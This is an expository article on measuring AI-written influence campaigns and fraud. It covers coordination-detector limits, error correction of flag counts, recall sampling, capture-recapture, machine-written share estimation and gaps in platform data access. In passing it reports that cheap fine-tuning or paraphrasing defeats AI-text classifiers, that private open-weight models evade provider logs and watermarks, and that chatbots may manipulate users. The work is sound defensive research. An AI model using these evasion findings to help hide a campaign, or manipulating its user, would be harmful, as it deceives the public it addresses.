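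The false positive rates are also uncertain because the 195 real channels may not all be organic. Antonakaki and Ioannidis know for certain only which channels they inserted, so some of the state-aligned channels that the detector flagged may have been coordinating.

TeleTwin's operators also never changed their methods in response to detection, and their channels had only two weeks of history. Real operations may use old accounts or hire people. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) found only small differences between campaign and ordinary accounts in some takedowns, and named human operators as one reason such accounts are hard to detect.

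Tests on real takedowns give less encouraging results. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) looked for accounts that acted on the same posts, links or hashtags at unusually similar times. They tested this on the 26 campaigns for which Seckin and colleagues had built comparison groups. Their best median F1 was 0.62, for reposts of the same post. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compared 20 earlier methods, whose highest median was 0.39. Even the 0.62 may be too high, because the method was given the size of each group and the dataset holds much shorter histories for ordinary accounts than for campaign accounts.

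Iannucci and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small or too loosely coordinated to find. They gave each pair of accounts a score of −log(p) − 1, where p is the probability of such similar timing by chance. The score averages 0 for unrelated accounts. For a fairly small group of k members among n accounts, the fast tests they analysed detect the group only if its average score μ satisfies

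μ > √n / (k − 1)

With 10,000 accounts, a group of 20 needs an average score above 5.3 to be detected, while a group of 100 needs about 1.0. After adjusting for each account's usual active hours, the average campaign scored only 0.73. At that score, a group would need about 138 members. TeleTwin's ten-channel campaigns were easier to find partly because there were only 195 other channels.

A tight cluster doesn't prove that there is a campaign. With the same allowance for usual hours, Iannucci and colleagues classed 51 combinations of campaign and signal as too faint to detect. In 47 of these, a search still found a group significantly more tightly connected than chance would predict. The median overlap with the real campaign was zero. Some of these groups could be the unlabelled campaigns that Seckin and colleagues warn about, but others may be people reacting to the same news.

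Combining signals generally gave worse results than using the best individual ones. In theory, adding M independent and equally strong signals lowers the detection limit by a factor of √M, but a typical pair of accounts overlapped on only one or two of the seven signals. A monitor who combines clues, as in record linkage, should therefore check that each added clue improves the result.

Platforms can use evidence that these tests leave out. Every influence network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, and Meta still found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. This is only partly reassuring, because the report covers the networks Meta caught. Some were small, including a Russian-linked one with 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts. Meta also reports that the operators of Doppelganger, a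 long-running Russian campaign, have branched out into several smaller, more varied ones.

### Running the test on one's own data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis have released their detector code, campaign labels and message identifiers, but they withhold the campaign texts and share the program that generates them only on request. A monitor can build a similar test in these steps:

1. Store every post from the chosen channels over a fixed period, including posts on other subjects. Use an earlier period to set the thresholds and a later one for the test.
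2. Write messages about invented organisations, and use web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register. Keep the campaign in the stored copy and never post it.
3. Vary one feature at a time, such as wording, timing or the number of channels. Include campaigns whose message makes up less than a tenth of their posts, and use more than one language model to write them.
4. Insert the same channels once with only their cover posts. If a detector flags them anyway, it is reacting to the cover and not to the campaign.
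5. Correct for posting volume. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) gives the example of two pairs of accounts with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. This was unusually high for the less active pair but below the typical chance level for the busier one. To find the chance level, shuffle the hashtags between accounts many times, keeping each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity the same.
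6. Generate each campaign several times. Report average precision and the number of true members among the top-ranked channels alongside the AUC.
7. Break down the false positives by language and political community, and give the number of channels in each group as well as the percentage.
8. Read the posts of the highest-ranked organic channels, since some may belong to a real campaign. If they do, remove them from the organic group and recalculate the error rates for every detector.

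## Estimating how much there is when detectors err

A monitor can test a detector on known campaigns to estimate how often it misses matches and how often it raises false alarms. The monitor needs both rates to estimate the number of matching posts from the number flagged.

In a hypothetical collection of a million posts, 2,000 are rewordings of campaign messages that a language model wrote. A detector with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.3% would correctly flag 1,200 of the rewordings and wrongly flag 2,994 of the other 998,000 posts. Only 29% of its 4,194 flags would be correct. Although it would miss 800 rewordings, it would flag more than twice as many posts as there are rewordings.

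### How the base rate distorts a count

The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only the number of rewordings in the million posts.

| True rewordings | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 2,999 | 3,119 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,994 | 4,194 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 2,940 | 14,940 | 80% |

If the campaign grows tenfold, from 200 posts to 2,000, the number of flags rises by only a third, so someone watching the flags could easily overlook the growth. The number of flags is higher than the true number of rewordings in the first two rows and lower in the third. At about 7,440 rewordings the two numbers would match, but only because the misses and the false alarms would cancel out.

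For rare content, the false positive rate matters more than recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

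Accuracy, the share of all posts that a detector classifies correctly, hides the problem. The detector in the example is 99.6% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments.

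### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen people for a disease with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It uses specificity, the share of non-matching posts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, which is 99.7% in the example. If p is the true share of rewordings, the flags are made up of correct and false ones:

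flagged share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

flagged share = p × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.004194 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.001194/0.597 = 0.002, or 2,000 posts in a million.

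The correction recovers the right number because the example uses the exact error rates. A real monitor has to estimate them from labelled posts, which can add a lot of uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

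The uncertainty of the corrected share is approximately

variance of p ≈ [variance of flagged share + p² × variance of recall + (1 − p)² × variance of false positive rate] / (recall + specificity − 1)²

When p is small, the last term in the square brackets usually dominates. Suppose the monitor estimates the false positive rate from 10,000 posts known not to match, and the detector flags about 30 of them. The 95% interval around the estimate of 2,000 is then about 200 to 3,800. With 100,000 known non-matching posts, the interval is still about 1,400 to 2,600.

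There is a much cheaper way if reviewers can recognise a true match. They label a random sample of the flagged posts, which measures precision directly, and the monitor calculates

true number = flags × precision / recall

This gives 4,194 × 0.286 / 0.6, or 2,000 again. Checking a sample of 1,000 flagged posts would give the number of correct flags among all 4,194 to within about 120. Reviewers can check posts against the campaign's messages when they have them, but they can't check for AI authorship in general, because people rarely recognise AI-written posts. In that case, the monitor has to use the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates from texts of known origin.

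The result also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) uses a language model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, then corrects the share of each category using human labels. This correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% using the agreed labels, but 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's.

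The correction can give a negative estimate, which is impossible. If the detector flagged only 2,500 of the million posts, the estimate would be about minus 840. Unless this is due to chance variation, the detector's false positive rate must have been lower than the monitor assumed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Its judge of whether two review comments were similar, GPT-5.4, wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes zero. That judge would be useless for finding a true share of 0.2%.

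When a detector flags nothing, the correction formula cannot recover the missed cases, whatever value is used for recall. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on conversations with AI agents reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### When the error rates change

A monitor who measures the error rates once and reuses them can report a trend that never happened. The true number is 2,000 in every row of this table.

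| What changed | Flags | Estimate if the analyst still assumes 60% and 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,194 | 2,000 |
| Recall fell to 20% | 3,394 | 660 |
| False positive rate rose to 0.4% | 5,192 | 3,670 |
| Both | 4,392 | 2,330 |

Recall could fall because the operator started to reword more heavily. The analyst would then report that the campaign had shrunk by two-thirds, and a platform might credit its new policy. The false positive rate could rise because a news event led many unconnected people to post similar text. An increase of a tenth of a percentage point would make the campaign appear to grow by more than 80%. In the last row, the two errors nearly cancel out, so a stable estimate isn't reassuring either.

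A trend can therefore be interpreted only if the monitor remeasures recall, along with precision or the false positive rate, in each period. Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retest the labelling model on expert-labelled posts. They distrust a sudden rise until they have relabelled the same posts, because false positives inflate the measured share of rare content. Anyone monitoring reworded text should be equally suspicious of a sudden fall.

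The detector can also change, for instance when a company updates the language model behind it. The monitor should then run the new version on some of the old posts, so that both periods have a count from the same version.

### Measuring recall when misses are rare

The detector in the example left 995,806 posts unflagged, and 800 of them, or about one in 1,245, are rewordings. If a reviewer labels a random sample of 2,000 unflagged posts, there is a one in five chance of finding no rewordings, which would give an estimated recall of 100%. Finding one would give an estimate of 71%, and finding three would give 45%.

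Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly sampled items a monitor must label to estimate a rare share to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. For a share of one in 1,000, they got 95,941. By the same formula, the example needs about 119,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, labeling would take about 1,000 hours, and the monitor would have to repeat it every period.

Stratified sampling reduces the labeling work. The monitor gives every unflagged post a rough score, such as its embedding similarity to the campaign's messages, and divides the posts into groups by score. Reviewers label a random sample from each group. The monitor multiplies the share of misses in each sample by the size of its group and adds up the results to estimate the total number of misses. In the example, the groups might look like this.

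| Similarity to the campaign's messages | Unflagged posts | Misses among them | Posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 600 | 4,400 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 160 | 7,400 |
| Low | 885,806 | 40 | 11,000 |

This gives the same precision as before with about 23,000 labels. The monitor doesn't know the number of misses in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the groups. The invented score used here makes the saving larger than they found in their own tests, where the best stratified designs saved up to half of the labels in a simulation and between 15% and 42% on six Reddit forums.

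A poor score wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because a person decides whether each sampled post is a match. The sample should include the low-scoring group because heavily reworded posts may be there, and each miss that a reviewer finds in it represents about 80 posts.

Pinterest uses a related method. It samples content with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and weights each item by one divided by that probability. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as much rule-breaking content as samples based on views alone. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

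All of these methods need reviewers who can recognise a miss when they read one. The monitor can avoid this requirement by using test items, which are AI rewordings of the campaign's messages added to the stored posts, as in the earlier check on word overlap. If the detector flags 180 of 300 test items, recall is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 66%. Robach and colleagues consider missed links harder to estimate than false ones, because records of the same person can differ in many ways.

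Test items measure recall only for the kinds of rewording that the monitor thought of. If the operator uses a different model or prompt, the detector might find 60% of the test items but only 20% of the real posts (the second row of the table of changes). The monitor can reduce this risk by making test items with several models, making new ones each period, and reporting recall separately for light and heavy rewording. Labeling a modest stratified sample of real posts also helps. If the detector misses many more posts in that sample than the monitor expected from the test items, the test items are too easy.

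### Two detectors and the posts neither found

Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two detectors. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose two other detectors search the same million posts, and reviewers remove all the false flags. The first has found 800 rewordings and the second 500, and 250 posts are on both lists. The first detector therefore found half of the second one's posts. If it also found half of all rewordings, there must be 1,600:

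total = found by first × found by second / found by both = 800 × 500 / 250 = 1,600

The two lists contain 1,050 different posts, so the method estimates that both missed another 550. This estimate doesn't require labeling any unflagged posts.

The true total is 2,000, so the estimate is 20% too low. The formula assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find a post the first one found than any other post. If that were true, the detectors would have only 200 posts in common. But they probably miss the same kinds of posts. Suppose half of the rewordings are light and half are heavy. The first detector finds 60% of the light ones and 20% of the heavy ones, while the second finds 37.5% and 12.5%. They then find 800 and 500 posts in total, with 250 in common, as in the example. Light rewordings are easier for both detectors to find, which makes the overlap larger than the formula assumes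 and the estimate too low.

The same three numbers could also arise if 400 of the 2,000 posts were so heavily reworded that neither detector could ever find them, and the detectors worked independently on the other 1,600. The estimate would then be exactly right for those 1,600 but leave out the other 400. We can't tell from the overlap how many such posts there are, if any.

It helps to choose detectors that use different evidence, such as one that compares meaning and one that uses timing and links, rather than two embedding models. But they shouldn't be designed to complement each other, because if one finds mostly copies and the other mostly rewordings, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. False flags that reviewers failed to remove also raise the estimate, since they will rarely appear on both lists. With 200 false flags on the first list and 100 on the second, the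 estimate would be 1,000 × 600 / 250, or 2,400.

### Estimating the machine-written share of a whole collection

Another approach estimates what share of a whole body of text came from language models, without any matching. It relies on words that models use more often than people do.

Suppose a single word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI-written ones and 1.4% of the sentences in a collection. The AI-written share of the collection is then (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the word as a very weak detector, whose recall is 5% and whose false positive rate is 1%.

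Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this with a whole vocabulary of adjectives. They took old peer reviews as examples of human writing and had a language model write reviews of the same kind of papers. For each sentence x, they calculated the probability P(x) of its adjectives in human text and the probability Q(x) in AI-written text. They then chose the AI share α that made the collection as a whole most probable, by maximising

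sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found no significant sign of this in reviews for the Nature journals. The method estimates the share across a whole set of reviews without deciding whether any one of them is AI-written, so it can work even when individual texts are too ambiguous to classify.

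Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has questioned this kind of method because the result depends on which model and prompts researchers use to produce the AI examples. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that used it on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated an AI share of 35% and the other 18%.

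Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use without relying on examples of AI text. They extend each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common it would be without language models. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, must have had AI assistance. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a larger set gives a higher minimum, and they use the highest reliable minimum as their estimate. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025.

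They estimate that 52% of full papers from 2024 contain LLM-assisted text. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared earlier studies and put the figure for 2024 at around 10% of papers, or slightly more. Much of the difference probably comes from older methods that measured only the rise in a word's frequency, which gives a lower bound. In the example of "these", that bound would be 17% instead of 25%.

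The 89% is also the share of papers with signs of AI anywhere in them, so it doesn't mean models wrote 89% of the text. In random 255-word passages, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) shows a similar effect with a classifier, which flagged 2.1% of British parliamentary motions from 2026 when it judged each text as a whole, but 15.5% when one flagged paragraph was enough. The same change raised the share for Swedish motions from 6.5% to 9.4%. Checking every paragraph gives the classifier more chances both to find AI text and to make mistakes.

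The word-trend method would be harder to use on social media. Holzwarth and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 100,000 documents a year, and posts have far fewer words than papers. The words people use in posts also change quickly with the news, so five years of old data may predict them badly. People may also pick up words from AI, which would make human writing look machine-written.

### A measurement in disinformation data

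*Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to look for AI-written text in social media posts that fact-checkers had matched to claims they had checked. Two classifiers together flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023. The classifiers' lowest precision on labelled test sets was 93%, so the researchers concluded that AI had written or modified at least 1.7% of the posts from 2023.

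That conclusion doesn't follow, because at least half of the texts in every test set were AI-written. On the test set of social media posts, the classifiers had a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. If 2% of posts were AI-written, those rates would give a precision of about 48%.

The posts from 2021 offer a better check. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so most of the 0.93% were probably false positives. If the false positive rate was the same in 2023 and recall was 50%, the corrected AI share is 1.9%. With 99% recall, the highest from any of the test sets, it is 0.9%. The researchers' figure is therefore plausible, but largely because the misses and false positives happen to cancel out. The doubling between the two years is better evidence than either percentage, provided the false positive rate stayed the same.

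*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measures AI use in scientific preprints with both Liang and colleagues' method and a commercial classifier, Pangram. It corrects for errors using results on papers from before modern language models.

### How well classifiers work on short posts

AI-text classifiers can do well on unedited output from a familiar model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested them on tweets about controversial subjects, half written by people and half by AI. The commercial classifier GPTZero was correct about 94.5% of the time when GPT-4o wrote a tweet from a description of its topic and stance.

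The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets. GPTZero's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. No ready-made classifier exceeded 61% on any of the fine-tuned models. Human readers reached 54%. Fine-tuning a model cost the researchers $26 at most, so a campaign could easily afford it.

Rewording a human post with GPT-4o also made detection harder, even without fine-tuning. GPTZero was right 69% of the time after one paraphrase. Its accuracy rose to 78% after three, perhaps because each round replaced more of the human wording with GPT-4o's.

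How well the Rogan-Gladen correction works depends on these accuracies. On an evenly split test set, its denominator is twice the accuracy, minus 1. The denominator is 0.89 at 94.5% accuracy but 0.22 at 61%, where dividing by it multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 4.5. At 50%, the denominator is zero, and the flags contain no information about how much AI text there is.

Classifiers do better when they are trained on text similar to what they have to detect. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had a small language model write political replies and trained classifiers to label replies as human, prompted or fine-tuned. With their best combination of features, the F1 score was 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German for prompted replies, and 0.64 and 0.69 for fine-tuned replies. These scores are probably optimistic for a real campaign, since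 a monitor won't usually have examples from the operator's private model to train on.

### Why a machine-written share is not a harm rate

Even a perfect estimate of the machine-written share wouldn't measure harm. Suppose people used AI to write or polish 200,000 of the million posts, including the campaign's 2,000. If ordinary users start using AI more and that number rises to 300,000, the machine-written share increases from 20% to 30% while the campaign stays the same size.

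Many people use AI to write in a foreign language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority had AI assistance in 2025, compared with 37% from countries with one. This does not mean that papers from the first group are twice as harmful. Macko and colleagues' classifiers flagged 3.3% of the fake articles and 2.6% of the real ones in a set of American election news, so a flag is of little use for judging whether an article is fake. Most of the fake articles were not flagged, so counting AI text would also miss most of the harm.

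It is more direct to sample posts and label them for the harm itself, whoever wrote them. Pinterest's measure does this and weights each item by its views:

harm rate = views of harmful items / views of all items

A monitor who wants the harmful AI-written share can then examine the harmful posts for links to a known campaign. If the result is a share of views, the error rates must also be weighted by views, because one false flag on a post with a million views can outweigh hundreds of correct flags on posts that almost nobody saw.

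### What to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which measure to use, who decides the right answer, or which posts to test on. A platform could satisfy the wording with a number like the 99.6% above. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall. Dobi and colleagues add a confidence interval to every estimate and store the sampled items, their weights, the labels, and the model and prompt versions so that someone can audit the estimate later.

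An honest report on the million posts would contain at least the following. The details are invented.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a match | A post that restates one of the campaign's known messages; denials don't count |
| What the monitor searched | A million public posts in English from two named platforms, 1 to 7 March |
| Uncorrected count | 4,194 flags |
| Precision, and who judged it | 28.6%; two reviewers confirmed 286 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags |
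| Recall, and how recent it is | 60%; the detector found 180 of 300 test items, which three models reworded that week |
| Corrected count | 2,000 posts, with a 95% interval from about 1,700 to 2,300 |
| Versions | The detector, threshold and prompts, and any changes since the last report |

The interval covers only chance variation in the two samples. The operator's posts may be more heavily reworded than the test items, so the report should also give the estimate for other plausible values of recall. If the detector finds only 40% of the real rewordings, the same flags imply 3,000 posts, and if it finds 20%, they imply 6,000.

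## What the monitor cannot see

The corrected count of 2,000 rewordings covers only the million public posts that the monitor searched. If the operator had sent another 10,000 through private WhatsApp groups, the estimate would still be 2,000, with the same interval. To learn anything about messages outside the collection, the monitor needs another source of data, which will have its own biases.

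### Encrypted messages

WhatsApp has more than two billion users and encrypts their messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipients can read them. Researchers can still see some messages through a tipline, a phone number to which people forward messages they want fact-checked. First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* describes one that 24 newsrooms ran during Brazil's 2018 election. Researchers can also join public groups, whose invitation links are shared openly.

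In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) used public groups to test how well a tipline reflects what people share. Their tipline received 157,995 messages over four months around the 2019 Indian general election. They compared these with about 670,000 text messages and 1.3 million images from more than 5,000 public groups that discussed politics. They matched texts by embedding similarity and images by a digital fingerprint that hardly changes when someone saves the image in another format.

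The tipline received 67% of the images that people had shared more than 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of the text messages shared that often, although the embedding model probably missed some matches. Published fact-checks and the tweets they dealt with matched only 10% of these popular texts. About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, which suggests that they had already circulated in private chats.

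The researchers could only compare the tipline with public groups, so a monitor can't use these percentages to estimate what share of private messages a tipline catches. The reverse comparison gives some idea of what is missing from public groups. Of the 23,597 distinct images sent to the tipline, only 25% matched anything in the groups. Some of the others may have been spam, but many probably came from smaller groups or personal chats.

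A tipline also receives only messages that somebody thought worth checking, so a false message that is convincing enough to go unquestioned may never arrive. Advertising affects the sample too. Of the messages with checkable claims, 82% were in Hindi or English, the languages in which the organisers had advertised most. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that attackers could flood a tipline with misleading submissions.

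The number of tips is therefore a poor measure of reach. The largest election rumour was that voters should ask for a "challenge vote" if their name was missing from the voter list. People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. A monitor can tell that the rumour was widespread, but not whether it reached a hundred thousand people or ten million.

Public groups have a different bias. *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections* (Muffett) quotes a report on a study of partisan groups in India. Most of the content was not misinformation or hate speech, but the researchers said that groups where such material flowed freely might have kept them out.

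### Platforms that give researchers little data

On other platforms the posts are public, but researchers often can't collect enough of them. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, a year later. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and the means of producing it. If a monitor can search Telegram but not Facebook, a campaign that ran on both may appear to be almost entirely on Telegram.

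In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from services with more than 45 million users there. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, explains both. For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. For non-public data, a national regulator must first vet the researchers. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks", such as threats to elections.

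The public route took effect in 2023, but X approved nobody for the first five months and only 4.7% of applicants in May 2024, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). The access it granted was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It also decided that X could not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public posts (collect them automatically from the site).

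X then promised free access and permission to scrape, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* reports that X has six months to carry it out, and that the European Board for Digital Services had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a provisional finding that TikTok and Meta also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

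The vetted route opened in October 2025. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they worked at universities because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

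Other applicants had made little more progress. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) recorded 49 applications by 19 May, all still under assessment. In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had not approved any.

Even a faster process would still work poorly for cross-platform tracking, because researchers must apply separately for each platform. Only people affiliated with a research organisation qualify, which excludes many journalists and fact-checkers. Goanta and Iamnitchi also expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data, so others couldn't easily check a published count.

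The Act may eventually also give researchers access to some model providers' records. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of regulated services in August 2026. But it classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so it isn't clear whether researchers could request the texts that users generate with it.

For now, the main alternatives are scraping and data donation, in which people give researchers a copy of their own platform data. Scraping misses any post that the platform removes before the scraper reaches it. Data donation can show what volunteers saw, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a covert operator won't donate data. Boutopoulou describes plans for an independent UK body that would give researchers data they can't get by either method, though it would take years to set up.

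### Neglected languages and other media

If a monitor collects only English posts, no correction will recover the Tamil ones. Collecting every language only partly solves this, because matching tools work better in some languages than in others. Vykopal and colleagues tested how often a correct fact-check appeared among the first ten results when the post and the fact-check were in the same language. The best model averaged 84% across 20 languages. Their source collection had posts in 27 languages, but they left out those with fewer than 100 posts. The omitted languages may well be the ones where the tools work worst.

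Translating everything into English first is a reasonable substitute, and the best English model averaged 83%. But the same model scored below 70% on German, so a monitor should test each language separately, even widely spoken ones. Translation can also remove slang and dialect, which makes posts by different people look more alike.

A text search also misses words inside pictures. Over 40% of the images sent to the Indian tipline were photographs of newspapers or other images with text. If the public groups had the same share, they would contain about 520,000 such images and 670,000 text messages, so a text search would miss nearly half of the written material.

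Software can extract text from images and transcribe speech, but its errors add to the detector's. Transcription and extraction errors are likely to be more common with decorative lettering, noisy recordings and less widely spoken languages. Image fingerprints avoid transcription, but they match copies of a picture, so they would miss the same sentence on a new background. Video is also a large gap. A monitor who searched only written posts would have missed the YouTube videos posted by the pro-China network Shadow Play.

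### Models that leave no records

An operator can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider has a log of the prompts or outputs. The operator can also turn off watermarking, because the watermarks companies use today depend on the program that picks each token, which the operator controls. EU marking requirements are unlikely to deter someone who is already running a covert campaign.

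In 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, was using its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Nobody knows how many other operators do the same, because provider reports mostly cover people who used the provider's own service.

Methods based on meaning, links and timing still work, because they don't depend on which model wrote the text. TeleTwin's invented campaigns came from an open-weight model, and embeddings detected most of them. Platforms and providers could also work together to estimate how many campaigns rely entirely on private models. If platforms found 40 campaigns with AI-written posts through account behaviour, and the large providers recognised text from 25 of them in their records, at most 15 relied entirely on private models, provided all the matches were correct. The real number could be lower,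 because some providers may have deleted the relevant logs. The estimate would also be a poor guide to campaigns that the platforms never found.

### Harm in one-to-one conversations

A fraudster may send the same opening message to thousands of people, but the conversation that follows is different for each victim. None of it appears in public, so the monitor has no copies to match. The same is true when a chatbot manipulates its user, and there may then be no operator to find.

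Victims' reports capture only part of fraud. Suppose 1,000 people report a romance scam. It has 10,000 victims if one in ten reports it, but 50,000 if one in fifty does, and we can't tell from the reports alone which rate is right. The missing victims include people who are too ashamed to come forward or who still trust the fraudster, so a fall in reports could mean that the scam has become more convincing.

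Reports are more useful for linking cases. Two victims may have received completely different messages but sent money to the same bank account, which is harder for a fraudster to replace than a sentence. Providers may also have part of the conversation if the fraudster used their model and they kept the logs.

To study manipulation by chatbots, researchers could ask users to donate their conversations. This would probably work best with people who suspect that something went wrong. Someone who was successfully manipulated may have no complaint, and people with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason to keep them private.

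### The case against watching more

A monitor could close some of these gaps by collecting more data, but the same tools can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Embeddings find people who agree with each other, whether or not they belong to a campaign. A government could submit one dissident's post and get a list of everyone who had expressed the same opinion in other words. Rewording protects both dissidents and propagandists from keyword searches, and a good paraphrase detector removes that protection. False alarms also affect some political communities more than others.

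Combining clues across platforms adds to the risk. Xiong and colleagues warn that language models can infer sensitive traits from pseudonymous posts, and that linkage tools can connect a person's accounts on different services. Someone who keeps a political account separate from a work account could lose their anonymity even if the monitor was looking for someone else.

The objection is stronger for private chats, which people use to talk to doctors, lawyers and journalists, or to organise where protest is dangerous. But rumours in private groups can do serious harm before any fact-checker hears of them. Kazemi and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the phone checks incoming images against fingerprints of known false ones and warns the user of any match, so no one else has to read the chat.

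One estimate is that matching on the phone could identify up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups. That seems optimistic, because the figure is based on the share of postings that came after the first tip (39% for images and 32% for texts), and fact-checkers would have to respond instantly to catch them all. The calculation also includes only items that somebody had sent to the tipline.

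The bigger problem for a monitor is that researchers can't count matches that only trigger a warning on someone's phone. Phones could report their matches, but that would put private chats under surveillance. Fingerprints would also miss most paraphrases. Comparing meanings would find more of them, but whoever controlled the list could add a political opinion to it.

Other safeguards involve similar losses. The table includes some of the conditions for vetted access from *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

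| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what people forward or donate | Chats that no participant chose to share | Messages nobody doubts, and people who don't volunteer |
| Remove names and phone numbers | The identity of people who send tips | Links between a tip and accounts on other platforms |
| Match on the phone and report nothing | The content of private chats | Any count of matches, and most paraphrases if the phone uses fingerprints |
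| Give researchers only the data their question requires | Users unconnected with the research | Campaigns on subjects the researchers did not expect |
| Vet researchers and their data security | Sensitive data held by platforms | Short-lived campaigns, which may end before approval |
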